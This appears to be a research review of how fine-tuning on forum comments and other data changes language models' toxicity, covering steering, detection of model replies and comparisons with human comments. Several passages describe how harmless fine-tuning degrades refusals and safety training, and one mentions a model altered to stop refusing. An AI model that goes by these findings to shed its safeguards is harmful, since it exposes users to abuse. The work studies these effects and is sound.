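To measure variety, they had a language model group comments that meant roughly the same thing. If p꜀ is the share of comments in group c, the *semantic entropy* is

H = −Σ꜀ p꜀ log p꜀

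The measure is zero when all comments say the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. The table gives the results for the keyword model, with 10 comments on each of 100 articles. The last column gives the number of equally common messages that would produce each result, assuming natural logarithms.

| Keyword temperature | Comment temperature | Semantic entropy | Equivalent number of messages |
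|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 1.1 |

The figures fall in the last three rows because the text turns into gibberish, and the language model rates pieces of gibberish as similar to each other.

Toxicity scores are hard to interpret at both ends of this table. At low temperatures, ten comments may contain only two distinct messages. If one happens to be rude, about half the comments on that article will be flagged, so the flag rate depends a lot on luck. At high temperatures, the classifier rates strings of unrelated words. If it gives them low scores, the average falls even though the readable comments are no milder.

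### More variety in a chat model

Ahmed and colleagues also ran a separate experiment in which greater variety did come with more toxicity on some measures. It tested a chat assistant, so there are no human comments to compare with. They used a collection of conversations in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen 2.5 7B on the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. One version learned from the answers alone, while the other learned to write keywords before the answer.

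At any given level of variety, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer rated the keyword version higher. On Perspective, the keyword version was better on five of the 14 attributes and worse on five related to toxicity, with no clear difference on the other four. In the first version of their paper, Ahmed and colleagues said that the keyword model did as well or better on nine measures. That matches the count, but it sounds more favourable than saying that the model did worse on five attributes, all related to toxicity.

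For each attribute, they estimated the probability that an answer from the ordinary version would score higher than one from the keyword version. A probability of 0.5 means no difference. This measure reflects how often one version scores higher, but not by how much. If every answer from the ordinary version scored 0.02 for toxicity and every answer from the keyword version scored 0.03, the probability would be zero, the lowest possible value, although hardly anyone would find either version rude. So it is unclear whether the keyword version would produce more answers that a moderator would want to remove.

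Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model that explores more widely also reaches rare and undesirable replies, but they did not test this. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose that 10% of a model's keywords are hostile, and that 80% of comments written from hostile keywords are toxic, compared with 2% of other comments. Then 9.8% of all comments are toxic. Raising the keyword temperature from 1 to 1.2, with nothing else changed, increases the share of hostile keywords to 13.8% and the share of toxic comments to 12.8%.

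A chat assistant trained on preferred answers rarely gives rude replies, so it makes sense that more variety would produce more of them. Rude comments are probably less rare on r/news, and for some stories they may be the norm. If so, a higher keyword temperature would make the comments on those stories milder, as a higher temperature does for single tokens.

The experiment pooled answers from several temperatures, so it can't separate the effect of learning to write keywords from the effect of the higher keyword temperature. Scoring the keyword version with both temperatures set to 1 would separate them. If it were still more toxic on those five attributes, the higher keyword temperature could not be the cause.

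### Telling models' replies from people's

Pagan and colleagues asked whether social scientists can use language models as stand-ins for people on social media. They tested nine openly available models, four base and five instruction-tuned. Most had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one had 70 billion. Each model had to write one-sentence replies to real messages, imitating a particular user.

The X sample had 20 replies from each of 250 users, and the sample from the Reddit forum r/politics had 20 from each of 492 users. The Bluesky sample had 20 replies from each of 59 groups of similar accounts, rather than from individual users. In total, there were about 16,000 human replies for a model to imitate.

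The researchers tested five set-ups, each adding something to the one before. The first only asked the model for a reply. The second included a description of the user, which the language model GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies. The third added ten of those replies as examples, and the fourth added relevant older posts by the same user. In the fifth, they also fine-tuned the model on the full training set.

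To see how human the generated replies looked, the researchers trained a classifier to tell them from human messages, using equal numbers of each. The classifier was based on BERT, an older language model often used to sort text. They tested it on texts it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They call this a computational Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's.

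With only the description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. The other steps had different effects:

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2 to 6 points |
| Adding relevant older posts | Fell by about another 2 to 10 points |
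| Fine-tuning the model | Varied widely between models |

Fine-tuning helped the instruction-tuned models most, but it made some of the others, particularly base models, considerably easier to detect. This is surprising, since training on real replies should make a model write more like the people who wrote them. One reason may be that the base models already imitated users well once their prompt contained ten real replies, which left little for fine-tuning to improve. Fine-tuning on everyone's replies might even have made them write more like an average user and less like the one they were supposed to imitate.

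Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning only on top of all the other steps, so their results don't show what it does to a model with a simple prompt, which would be closer to how an ordinary comment generator works. The r/news generators, for example, are given an article but nothing about the person whose comment they are meant to imitate.

In their best set-ups, base models were still the hardest to detect, with classifier accuracies of about 75% to 85%. The largest model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the one that a second classifier rated most human-like usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%.

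Some of the remaining gap may come from the test rather than the models. Pagan and colleagues told the models to write one sentence, but people could write as much as they liked, so the classifier could have used length alone to tell their replies apart. They also drew the human half of the classifier's data at random from the training messages, which answered different posts from the ones the models answered. A fairer test would compare human and generated replies to the same posts.

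### Whether the models were too nice

To find out which features distinguished the models' replies from human ones, Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest on features such as word count, emoji count and sentiment. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a reply's toxicity score exceeds some value, and a feature's importance depends on how much the tests that use it help to separate human from generated replies. They took the toxicity score from toxic-bert, a free classifier by Unitary, the company behind Detoxify.

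Toxicity was among the most important features for nearly all models on all three platforms. In each model's best set-up, it became less important on Bluesky but rose into the top three on X and Reddit. Average word length became the most important feature on every platform.

The rise on X and Reddit doesn't necessarily mean the toxicity gap widened, because importance is relative. Suppose toxicity accounts for 10 of 100 units of importance, and better prompts cut everything else in half. Toxicity then accounts for 10 of 55 units, or 18%, even though the replies are no more or less toxic. The examples and older posts may have taught the models when to use hashtags and emojis without making their tone any more or less human.

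Toxicity's importance as a feature also doesn't show whether the human or the model comments were more toxic. Toxicity would be equally important if people wrote all the insults or if models did, because either way the score would help tell the two apart. Pagan and colleagues do not report which group had the higher toxicity scores. They also counted words related to 194 topics and emotions and found differences in categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism, but do not say which group used more of these words.

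*Being too nice online is a dead giveaway for AI bots* (Edwards, 2025), an Ars Technica news report on the study, describes an "overly friendly emotional tone" as the most persistent giveaway. That is plausible for the five instruction-tuned models, whose developers trained them to be polite. It is less obvious for base models, which had no such training and imitated human comments better.

Even if Edwards is right about the models in general, the claim may not apply to the fine-tuned ones. The main results on toxicity come from models that only had a description of the user in their prompt. The later results use each model's best set-up, which sometimes included fine-tuning. The study therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on comments makes a model milder than people. Publishing the average toxicity score for people and for each model in each set-up would answer the question, and Pagan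 and colleagues would already have computed the scores needed.

### How averages can match when comments don't

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Ahmed and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two fine-tuned comment generators | Nine models, fine-tuned in one of five set-ups |
| Human text | Top-level comments on r/news | Replies on X, Bluesky and r/politics |
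| Task | Comment on an article | Reply as a particular user or group |
| Toxicity classifier | Perspective | toxic-bert |
| What they compared | Distributions of scores | How well each feature separates human from generated replies |

But even with the same models and data, both findings could be correct. The total variation distance from the previous section helps to explain why. If d is the distance between human and generated comments, the best possible classifier on an equal mix of the two is right with probability

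(1 + d) / 2

An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.6. At a distance of 0.6, the flag rates of people and the model could differ by up to 60 points. They could also be identical, because the distance covers every difference between the texts, and most of those have nothing to do with toxicity. For example, a model that never made typos would be easy to tell apart from human commenters even if it insulted people just as often.

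A difference in toxicity that matters a lot on a forum can also be almost useless for telling whether a person or a model wrote a given comment. Suppose 10% of human comments and 15% of a model's comments are flagged. Moderators would notice, because the model would give them 50% more work per thousand comments. But a classifier that used only whether each comment was flagged would be right just 52.5% of the time. A detector that did no better than chance would be strong evidence of similar toxicity, but one that was right 80% of the time would be little evidence about toxicity either way.

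Toxicity can even be an important feature when both sides are equally toxic. Here is an invented case in which 10% of comments are toxic and half are short, for people as well as for the model:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and short | 10% | 0% |
| Toxic and long | 0% | 10% |
| Not toxic and short | 40% | 50% |
| Not toxic and long | 50% | 40% |

Neither toxicity nor length alone helps a classifier tell human comments from the model's, since toxic comments and long comments are equally common in both sets. A classifier that uses both can be right 60% of the time, because people's toxic comments are shorter than the model's. A random forest would find this pattern and rank toxicity as important. Ahmed and colleagues' correlation plots would reveal some differences of this kind, but only in correlations between Perspective's attributes, which don't include length.

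Imitating a forum's general tone is also different from giving the reply a particular person gave. Pagan and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each generated reply was to the real one, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The best set-ups produced replies that were harder to detect, but their median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When the researchers picked the most similar of 20 generated replies, the median rose to 0.36 on Reddit and 0.32 on X, but those replies weren't consistently harder to detect.

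They interpret this as a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of human comments. The low similarity is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because two people who reply to the same post often say quite different things. Judging a score of 0.20 would require knowing how similar human replies are to each other.

Toxicity scores are similarly limited because the classifier is given only the reply, not the post it answers. A reply such as "Exactly, well said" would get a low score even under a racist post. If a model agreed politely with racist posts more often than people do, its scores could still match theirs or be lower.

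The r/news data would allow a much stricter test than the one Ahmed and colleagues ran. A researcher could generate as many comments for each test article as people wrote, at a temperature of 1, and compare the flag rates article by article. If the comments were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 10% and 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 3,800 comments on each side. People wrote that many on about 95 articles. The test would need more because comments on the same article resemble each other, but the test set has about 29 times that number.

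## Experiments that change the training data

The surest way to find out how toxic comments affect a model is to train several copies of it on different amounts of toxic text and compare the results. Ahmed and colleagues compared one generator with its source, which can't isolate this effect. The model might have become nearly as toxic after training on something else, since several models became more toxic after training on harmless text.

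### Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch on a mixture of web text and 4chan posts. The web text was C4, the filtered corpus that Rae and colleagues also used. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which also supplied the training text for GPT-4chan, a publicly released comment generator. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

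They then had the models continue 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements about minorities and other groups. They scored the continuations with Perspective and report the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The output became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased, up to 20%. With 10% 4chan text, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

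The openings account for much of these scores, since the model trained without 4chan posts scored 41.4 on ToxiGen. The experiment doesn't show whether the models amplified 4chan's toxicity, because it didn't include human continuations of the same openings.

Besides being more abusive, 4chan posts are shorter and more informal than the text in C4, and they are written in reply to each other. Training another set of models on C4 plus posts from a polite forum would have shown how much of the increase came from the abuse.

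### Why toxicity became easier to remove

More surprisingly, the models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the others once Li and colleagues intervened in how the models generated text. Their proposed explanation depends on how a model represents toxicity.

As a model processes text, its components turn each token into lists of numbers called activations, which we can think of as points in space. If the points for toxic texts mostly lie on one side of a flat boundary and the points for harmless texts on the other, the model has a *linear representation* of toxicity. The direction straight across the boundary is the toxicity direction.

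A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers in each list, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

Suppose the toxicity direction is (1, 0) and the direction for informal language is (0.8, 0.6). Moving two units away from toxicity also reduces informality by 1.6 units, so the model's comments become stiff as well as polite. If the direction for informal language were (0.1, 0.99), the same move would reduce informality by only 0.2 units.

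Li and colleagues suspected that filtered training text contains too little abuse for a model to learn a separate direction for toxicity. They tested the general idea on a tiny model that represented twelve patterns with only four numbers. The directions for patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of them.

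*Inference-time intervention*, also called activation steering, uses the toxicity direction to change a model's output without changing its weights. It works as follows:

1. Run labelled texts through the model and record the activations of every attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 heads, and Li and colleagues used 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless.
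2. For each head, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the toxic texts from the harmless ones using a weighted sum of the activations. The weights give a toxicity direction v for that head.
3. Test the probes on texts they haven't seen, and keep the heads with the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues kept 30.
4. While the model is generating text, replace the activations x in those heads with x − αv at each token. A larger α pushes the model further from toxicity.

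The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. The gain is small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters because the method uses only the best heads.

The table shows the effects of steering. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

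| Intervention | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicity-Prompts, no 4chan | RealToxicity-Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
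| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model whose training data included 4chan posts ended up less toxic, but steering also damaged it more. Under strong steering, its loss was 3.23, meaning that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token had fallen by almost half. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the other model, because both give a loss of just under 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

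The difference may arise because the probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, so the directions may work best on that collection. With weak steering, the 4chan model does better on both collections with almost no downside, which is the strongest evidence for Li and colleagues' claim.

Steered toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan text. If more abuse only made the model's representation of toxicity clearer, steered toxicity should have kept falling. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

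### Whether this carries over to fine-tuning

The pretraining data for all of these models included 4chan posts, but someone building a comment generator usually starts with an already trained model and fine-tunes it on toxic text.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions and answers, and the extra toxicity disappeared. The model trained with 10% 4chan text then scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, against 39.3 for the one trained without it. After preference training, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. A comment generator normally gets no such training after it has learned from the comments, so nothing removes the toxicity it learned from them.

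There is less reason to expect fine-tuning on toxic comments to make toxicity easier to remove. A few thousand comments are a tiny amount of text compared with 20 billion tokens, and a finished model already has directions for most concepts. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple probe could still detect harmfulness in the activations after fine-tuning on harmless data had made the models worse at refusing. Fine-tuning may therefore change how a model acts on its representation of harm more than it changes the representation. If fine-tuning on toxic comments has the same effect, steering should still work on a comment generator, but no better than before fine-tuning.

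A researcher could fine-tune a model on a forum's comments, steer both the original and fine-tuned versions away from toxicity, and compare how much less toxic each becomes when steering reduces their general ability by the same amount.

### Chatbots fine-tuned on partly toxic conversations

The link between toxic data and toxic output also holds for fine-tuning. In *Optimus*, a paper mainly about a defence, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 40,000 short exchanges, using one version of the data with only harmless exchanges and another in which 30% had offensive replies. They then sent the chatbots 1,000 toxic messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and used a classifier to assess each reply together with the message it answered.

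The table gives the share of replies to toxic messages that the classifier flagged:

| Model | Harmless data only | 30% offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 8.8% | 50.8% |

Even the chatbots trained on offensive replies almost never gave toxic replies to harmless messages. They had learned which messages people tend to answer offensively, as well as how people word those answers.

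LLaMA-2-Chat's figure of 50.8% for toxic messages is well below the matching figure for its training data, which is close to 100%. The toxic messages came from collections in which Cheruvu and colleagues had selected exchanges with offensive replies, so nearly every training reply to messages like these was offensive. The 30% figure is lower because it is the average over all the training exchanges.

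In testing, the classifier also missed about 40% of offensive human replies. A model exactly as toxic as its source would therefore be flagged on about 60% of these messages. LLaMA-2-Chat came fairly close, while BlenderBot and BART were much milder. If 30% of all messages were toxic, as in the training data, the classifier would flag about 15% of LLaMA-2-Chat's replies and 18% of the human ones. On this reading, all three models were less toxic than their source.

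In a second experiment, 10% of the training data consisted of replies that agreed with abuse, expressed prejudice or ignored signs of distress. The classifier flagged 60% to 80% of the chatbots' replies to similar messages. The overall toxic share was smaller than in the first experiment, but the effect was larger. The two experiments used different classifiers and different kinds of harm, but they show that the overall share means little without the context in which the toxic replies appear. Cheruvu and colleagues tried only one toxic share for each kind of harm, so their results don't show how the effect grows between 0% and 30%, such as whether the first few percent matter most.

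The starting model also matters. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three recent models with about 30 billion parameters each on toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' own replies had average harassment scores of 24.7 for Qwen, 22.8 for Gemma and 8.8 for OLMo. After training on the same kind of replies, Qwen scored almost three times as high as OLMo, but these scores don't measure how abusive each model was before training.

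The wording of the training prompts can also change the result. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen 2 7B on 24,000 replies from the same forum, chosen to be both persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.362 on OpenAI's moderation endpoint. When the training prompts explicitly asked for a mean reply, the model was usually less abusive on later prompts that didn't ask for one, probably because it had learned to associate the abuse with the request. Comment generators normally train without such a request, so they can associate the abuse only with the post itself.

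### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

A model that becomes more toxic after fine-tuning may have learned from toxic text. If the model was instruction-tuned, fine-tuning may also have weakened its earlier training against abuse, which can happen even when the new data contain no abuse.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers on everyday tasks such as summarising a text. They had each model respond to 2,400 prompts before and after fine-tuning: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 highly toxic prompts from the same collection, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. They also tested the base versions of four of the models.

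| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | Not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. The share of Gemma 2B's responses flagged as toxic rose eightfold, and most of the flagged text came in response to the highly toxic openings. On the random sample, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

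These rates aren't comparable with Perspective's. The classifier detected hate, meaning abuse aimed at a group, so it could miss an ordinary insult. Hawkins and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so the model always outputs the most likely token, whereas people usually run comment generators at a higher temperature.

They suggest two explanations and a way to test each. If the models forget their safety training, their toxicity should return to the level of the base version. If they instead learn something from the new data, different models fine-tuned on the same data should end up about equally toxic.

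The table allows a rough test of whether forgetting explains the results. Forgetting is consistent with the results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B, whose rates ended up within a percentage point of their base versions' rates. But Gemma 2B's rate went well past that of its base version, and Llama 2's didn't move towards that of its own. The models' rates did become more alike. They ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, all but Gemma 2B's were between 5.8% and 7.3%, a narrow range given a margin of error of about one percentage point.

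That slightly favours the second explanation, but the base versions were also fairly close together, so both explanations predict similar numbers. The models may have learned from Dolly to respond directly to whatever the prompt contains, where they would previously have changed the subject or refused. They can't have learned abuse from Dolly, because it contains hardly any.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. The flag rate of Gemma 2 2B rose only from 0.6% to 0.8% in a version altered to stop refusing requests. The rate of Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a version fine-tuned for customer support. So removing refusals is not enough to make a model abusive, and fine-tuning for an ordinary business use can have a larger effect.

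### How much refusals matter

Most research on fine-tuning with harmless data measures whether a model agrees to dangerous or offensive requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also measured the toxicity of the answers to some requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, another collection of general instructions, using 14,624 examples from each after removing questions related to safety. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests, from writing insults to helping with crimes.

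Both models fulfilled many more of these requests after fine-tuning, whichever data they had trained on, but the exact share depended a lot on chance. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests in training runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples. A researcher who trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the data.

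Fraser and colleagues then had Llama answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, and fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one fine-tuned on the original answers. So the main cause of the harmfulness was something about the original answers, perhaps only that their style was unfamiliar to Llama, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give belong to the base versions. If they used those, the models had little safety training to lose. They may have fulfilled few requests at first because they weren't good at following instructions, and more later because they had learned how from Dolly and Alpaca. A base model would learn much less from training on its own answers. The results would then reflect learning to follow instructions more than forgetting to refuse.

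Fraser and colleagues also used Perspective to score the models' answers to requests to write hate speech, leaving out refusals. Mistral's answers became more toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly, averaging about 0.3, with some scoring far higher. Llama's average hardly changed.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to write more toxic text even if its answers are no more toxic on average, because the model may answer more requests. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 hateful requests and 10% of its answers are toxic, which makes two toxic answers. If it answers 80 after fine-tuning and 10% are still toxic, it writes eight toxic answers.

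By contrast, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning, probably because people can fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, where OpenAI adds its own safety measures. But some of its remaining answers were more toxic than anything the original model had written, which counting refusals alone would have missed.

Refusals probably matter less for comment generators, since nobody asks them to write hate speech. Their toxicity depends on what they write about an article or a post. Hawkins and colleagues' test is closer to that situation, because most of its prompts are unfinished sentences.

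*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers more direct evidence that harmless data can release harmful behavior already in the model. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on Dolly, along with copies from which they had first removed parts involved in producing harmful answers. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30 and its copy 0.04. If Dolly had taught the models to be harmful, it should have taught the copies too. The result was weaker for the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 0.22 against 0.15 for its copy. The removal may have missed part of the mechanism in that model, or some of the harm may have had another source.

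Data that is false but not toxic can also raise a model's toxicity. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions. With 800 examples, the output's average Perspective score was 0.24, the highest of any dataset tried, including one with 1,000 examples. Online comments contain many false statements, so falsehoods as well as insults might contribute to a forum's effect on a model.

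### Reddit replies in a counterspeech model

The counterspeech experiment by Cima and colleagues is one of the few with toxicity figures for the training data and for the model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B on the pairs from political forums on Reddit and on a small set of counterspeech examples called MultiCONAN. They report about 7,500 Reddit pairs in one place and about 5,000 in another. They counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

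The table shows four of their 36 versions, each with 128 replies to toxic comments. The version in the last row used a set of replies by people intervening in hateful Reddit conversations, and its prompt also included ten earlier comments by the person the model was answering.

| Fine-tuning data | Toxic share of the data | Toxic share of the model's replies | Mean score of the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
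| None | – | 0% | 0.05 |
| MultiCONAN | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit pairs | 5.0% and 19.4% | 13.3% | 0.18 |
| Reddit interventions | 1.5% | 5.5% | 0.17 |

Adding the Reddit pairs raised the flag rate from 0.8% to 13.3%. Across all versions of the system, adding them multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. Most of this toxicity probably came from the Reddit replies, since fine-tuning on MultiCONAN alone produced only one toxic reply out of 128. But MultiCONAN is a weak control because it has only 500 pairs, which gave the model far less opportunity to drift from its earlier training.

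It is harder to tell whether the model was milder than its training data. MultiCONAN and the Reddit interventions both consist of answers to hateful messages, and their toxicity figures are so low that they presumably cover only the answers. If so, the model's 13.3% should be compared with roughly 18%, the average for the two datasets combined. But 13.3% is only 17 of 128 replies, which gives a margin from about 8% to 20%, and that includes 18%. The versions that included Reddit pairs had lower rates on average, 9.9% without the user's earlier comments and 7.6% with them, so the models seem likely to have been somewhat milder than their training data.

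Even that depends on the model's task. It was prompted to reply respectfully, as a moderator, which should make its replies milder than ordinary Reddit comments. But every comment it answered was toxic, and toxic comments tend to attract toxic replies, whereas the Reddit pairs were a general sample.

The last row of the table is the strangest because the model wrote seven toxic replies out of 128, although only 1.5% of the interventions were toxic, which would predict about two. Weakened safety training or copying could explain this. About 27% of this version's replies were very short, cut off or contained a long passage copied from the toxic comment. A reply that repeats an insult can get a high toxicity score even if it objects to the insult.

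The two measures also give different results. The models trained on interventions and on Reddit pairs had almost the same mean score, but the Reddit model crossed the threshold more than twice as often. In Cima and colleagues' statistical model, the interventions even had a larger effect on the mean than the Reddit pairs did. Replies that discuss someone's abusive language may get middling scores without being rude, which would raise the mean more than the flag rate.

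### Separating learned toxicity from released toxicity

A comment generator can thus be toxic because it learned abuse from the comments it was fine-tuned on, or because fine-tuning weakened the earlier safety training that had held abuse back. Cleaning the comments would help in the first case but not in the second, which would call for a different starting model or for repeating the safety training.

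Three flag rates on the same posts are enough for a first estimate. Let A be the rate of the original model, B its rate after fine-tuning on harmless comments, and C its rate after fine-tuning on the real ones. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

where B − A is the released part and C − B the learned part. For Cima and colleagues' system, with MultiCONAN standing in for harmless comments, A is 0%, B is 0.8% and C is 13.3%, so nearly all of the toxicity appears to be learned. Cheruvu and colleagues' chatbots have a B and a C but no A. LLaMA-2-Chat's 8.8% after harmless fine-tuning could be something it started with or something the fine-tuning released, while the 42 points between 8.8% and 50.8% came from the offensive replies.

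It is hard to find harmless comments that otherwise resemble the real ones. One option is to rewrite the real comments. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, to remove the toxicity from 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages. The goal was safer training data, but the same method would provide a matched control, because the topics and the order of the messages stay the same.

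But the rewritten messages would sound like a chatbot, and Fraser and colleagues' test with Llama's own answers suggests that familiar text changes a model less than new text does. Training on the rewritten messages might then release less toxicity than training on human comments would, and the difference would wrongly count as learned toxicity. Polite comments that people wrote on the same posts avoid this problem, but they may be longer than the toxic ones or come from different discussions. If both controls gave a similar B, the estimate would be fairly reliable. Both control datasets also need to be the same size as the real one, and each version needs several training runs with different seeds.

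Repeating the experiment with a base model gives a useful check, because a base model has no safety training to weaken. These invented flag rates show what to look for:

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5% | 0.5% |
| After harmless comments | 5% | 5% |
| After the real comments | 20% | 20% |

In this case, fine-tuning on harmless comments doesn't change the base model's toxicity but returns the instruction-tuned model to the base model's level, as would be expected if it had forgotten its instruction tuning. The real comments then add 15 points to both models' toxicity.

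The two parts don't always simply add up. In this example, safety training blocks nine out of ten toxic comments. If it had survived the fine-tuning intact, the model would have learned just as much from the real comments, but only 2% of its own comments would have been toxic. Most of the toxicity in the bottom right cell therefore needed both causes, and preventing either one would have removed most of it.

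*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how much each token in the training data contributes to a model's toxicity, mainly to suppress the harmful tokens during training. Researchers could apply this method to a comment generator to see whether the insults in its training comments have the most influence. If ordinary comments had as much influence as abusive ones, that would point to released toxicity.

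A researcher could also vary the toxic share, as Li and colleagues did, while keeping the total number of comments fixed, and plot the model's flag rate at shares of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The line's height at 0%, minus the original model's rate, gives the released part. Its slope shows how much each additional toxic comment changes the flag rate. Each toxic comment should replace a polite one on the same post, so that the slope reflects toxicity and not a change of subject.

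## Models that are only prompted to write comments

A language model can also write comments without fine-tuning, from a prompt that describes the task. Its weights stay the same, so its toxicity depends on its earlier training and on the prompt. Prompted models therefore help show what fine-tuning adds. If a model's comments become as toxic as human ones when its prompt includes a few example comments, fine-tuning isn't needed to reach that level.

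### Imitating real users on X

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 people who posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the tweets those people had replied to. The dataset has about 3,900 human replies and about as many from each model under each prompt. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and much smaller Gemma 3, two Mistral models (7 and 123 billion parameters) and two DeepSeek models (7 and 671 billion).

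Nudo and colleagues tried two prompts:

| | Politics only | User's own tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Score for political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right) | Yes | No |
| 30 of the user's tweets | No | Yes |
| Username and bio | No | Yes |
| Limit of 100 characters | Yes | Yes |
| Replies scoring above 0.6 on Perspective | Few, for all six models | More, and above the human rate for both Google models |

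About 5% of the human replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points if the replies are independent, so this is a fairly solid baseline. A model given only a user's politics wrote much milder replies than the user did. When given 30 tweets to imitate, Gemini and Gemma wrote more toxic replies than the people they were imitating, even without any change to the models' weights.

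The character limit may have affected this comparison, because it applied only to the models. Half of the human replies were 49 to 127 characters long, while half of Gemini's replies in the second set-up were 35 to 74. An insult takes up more of a short reply, which could raise the reply's score.

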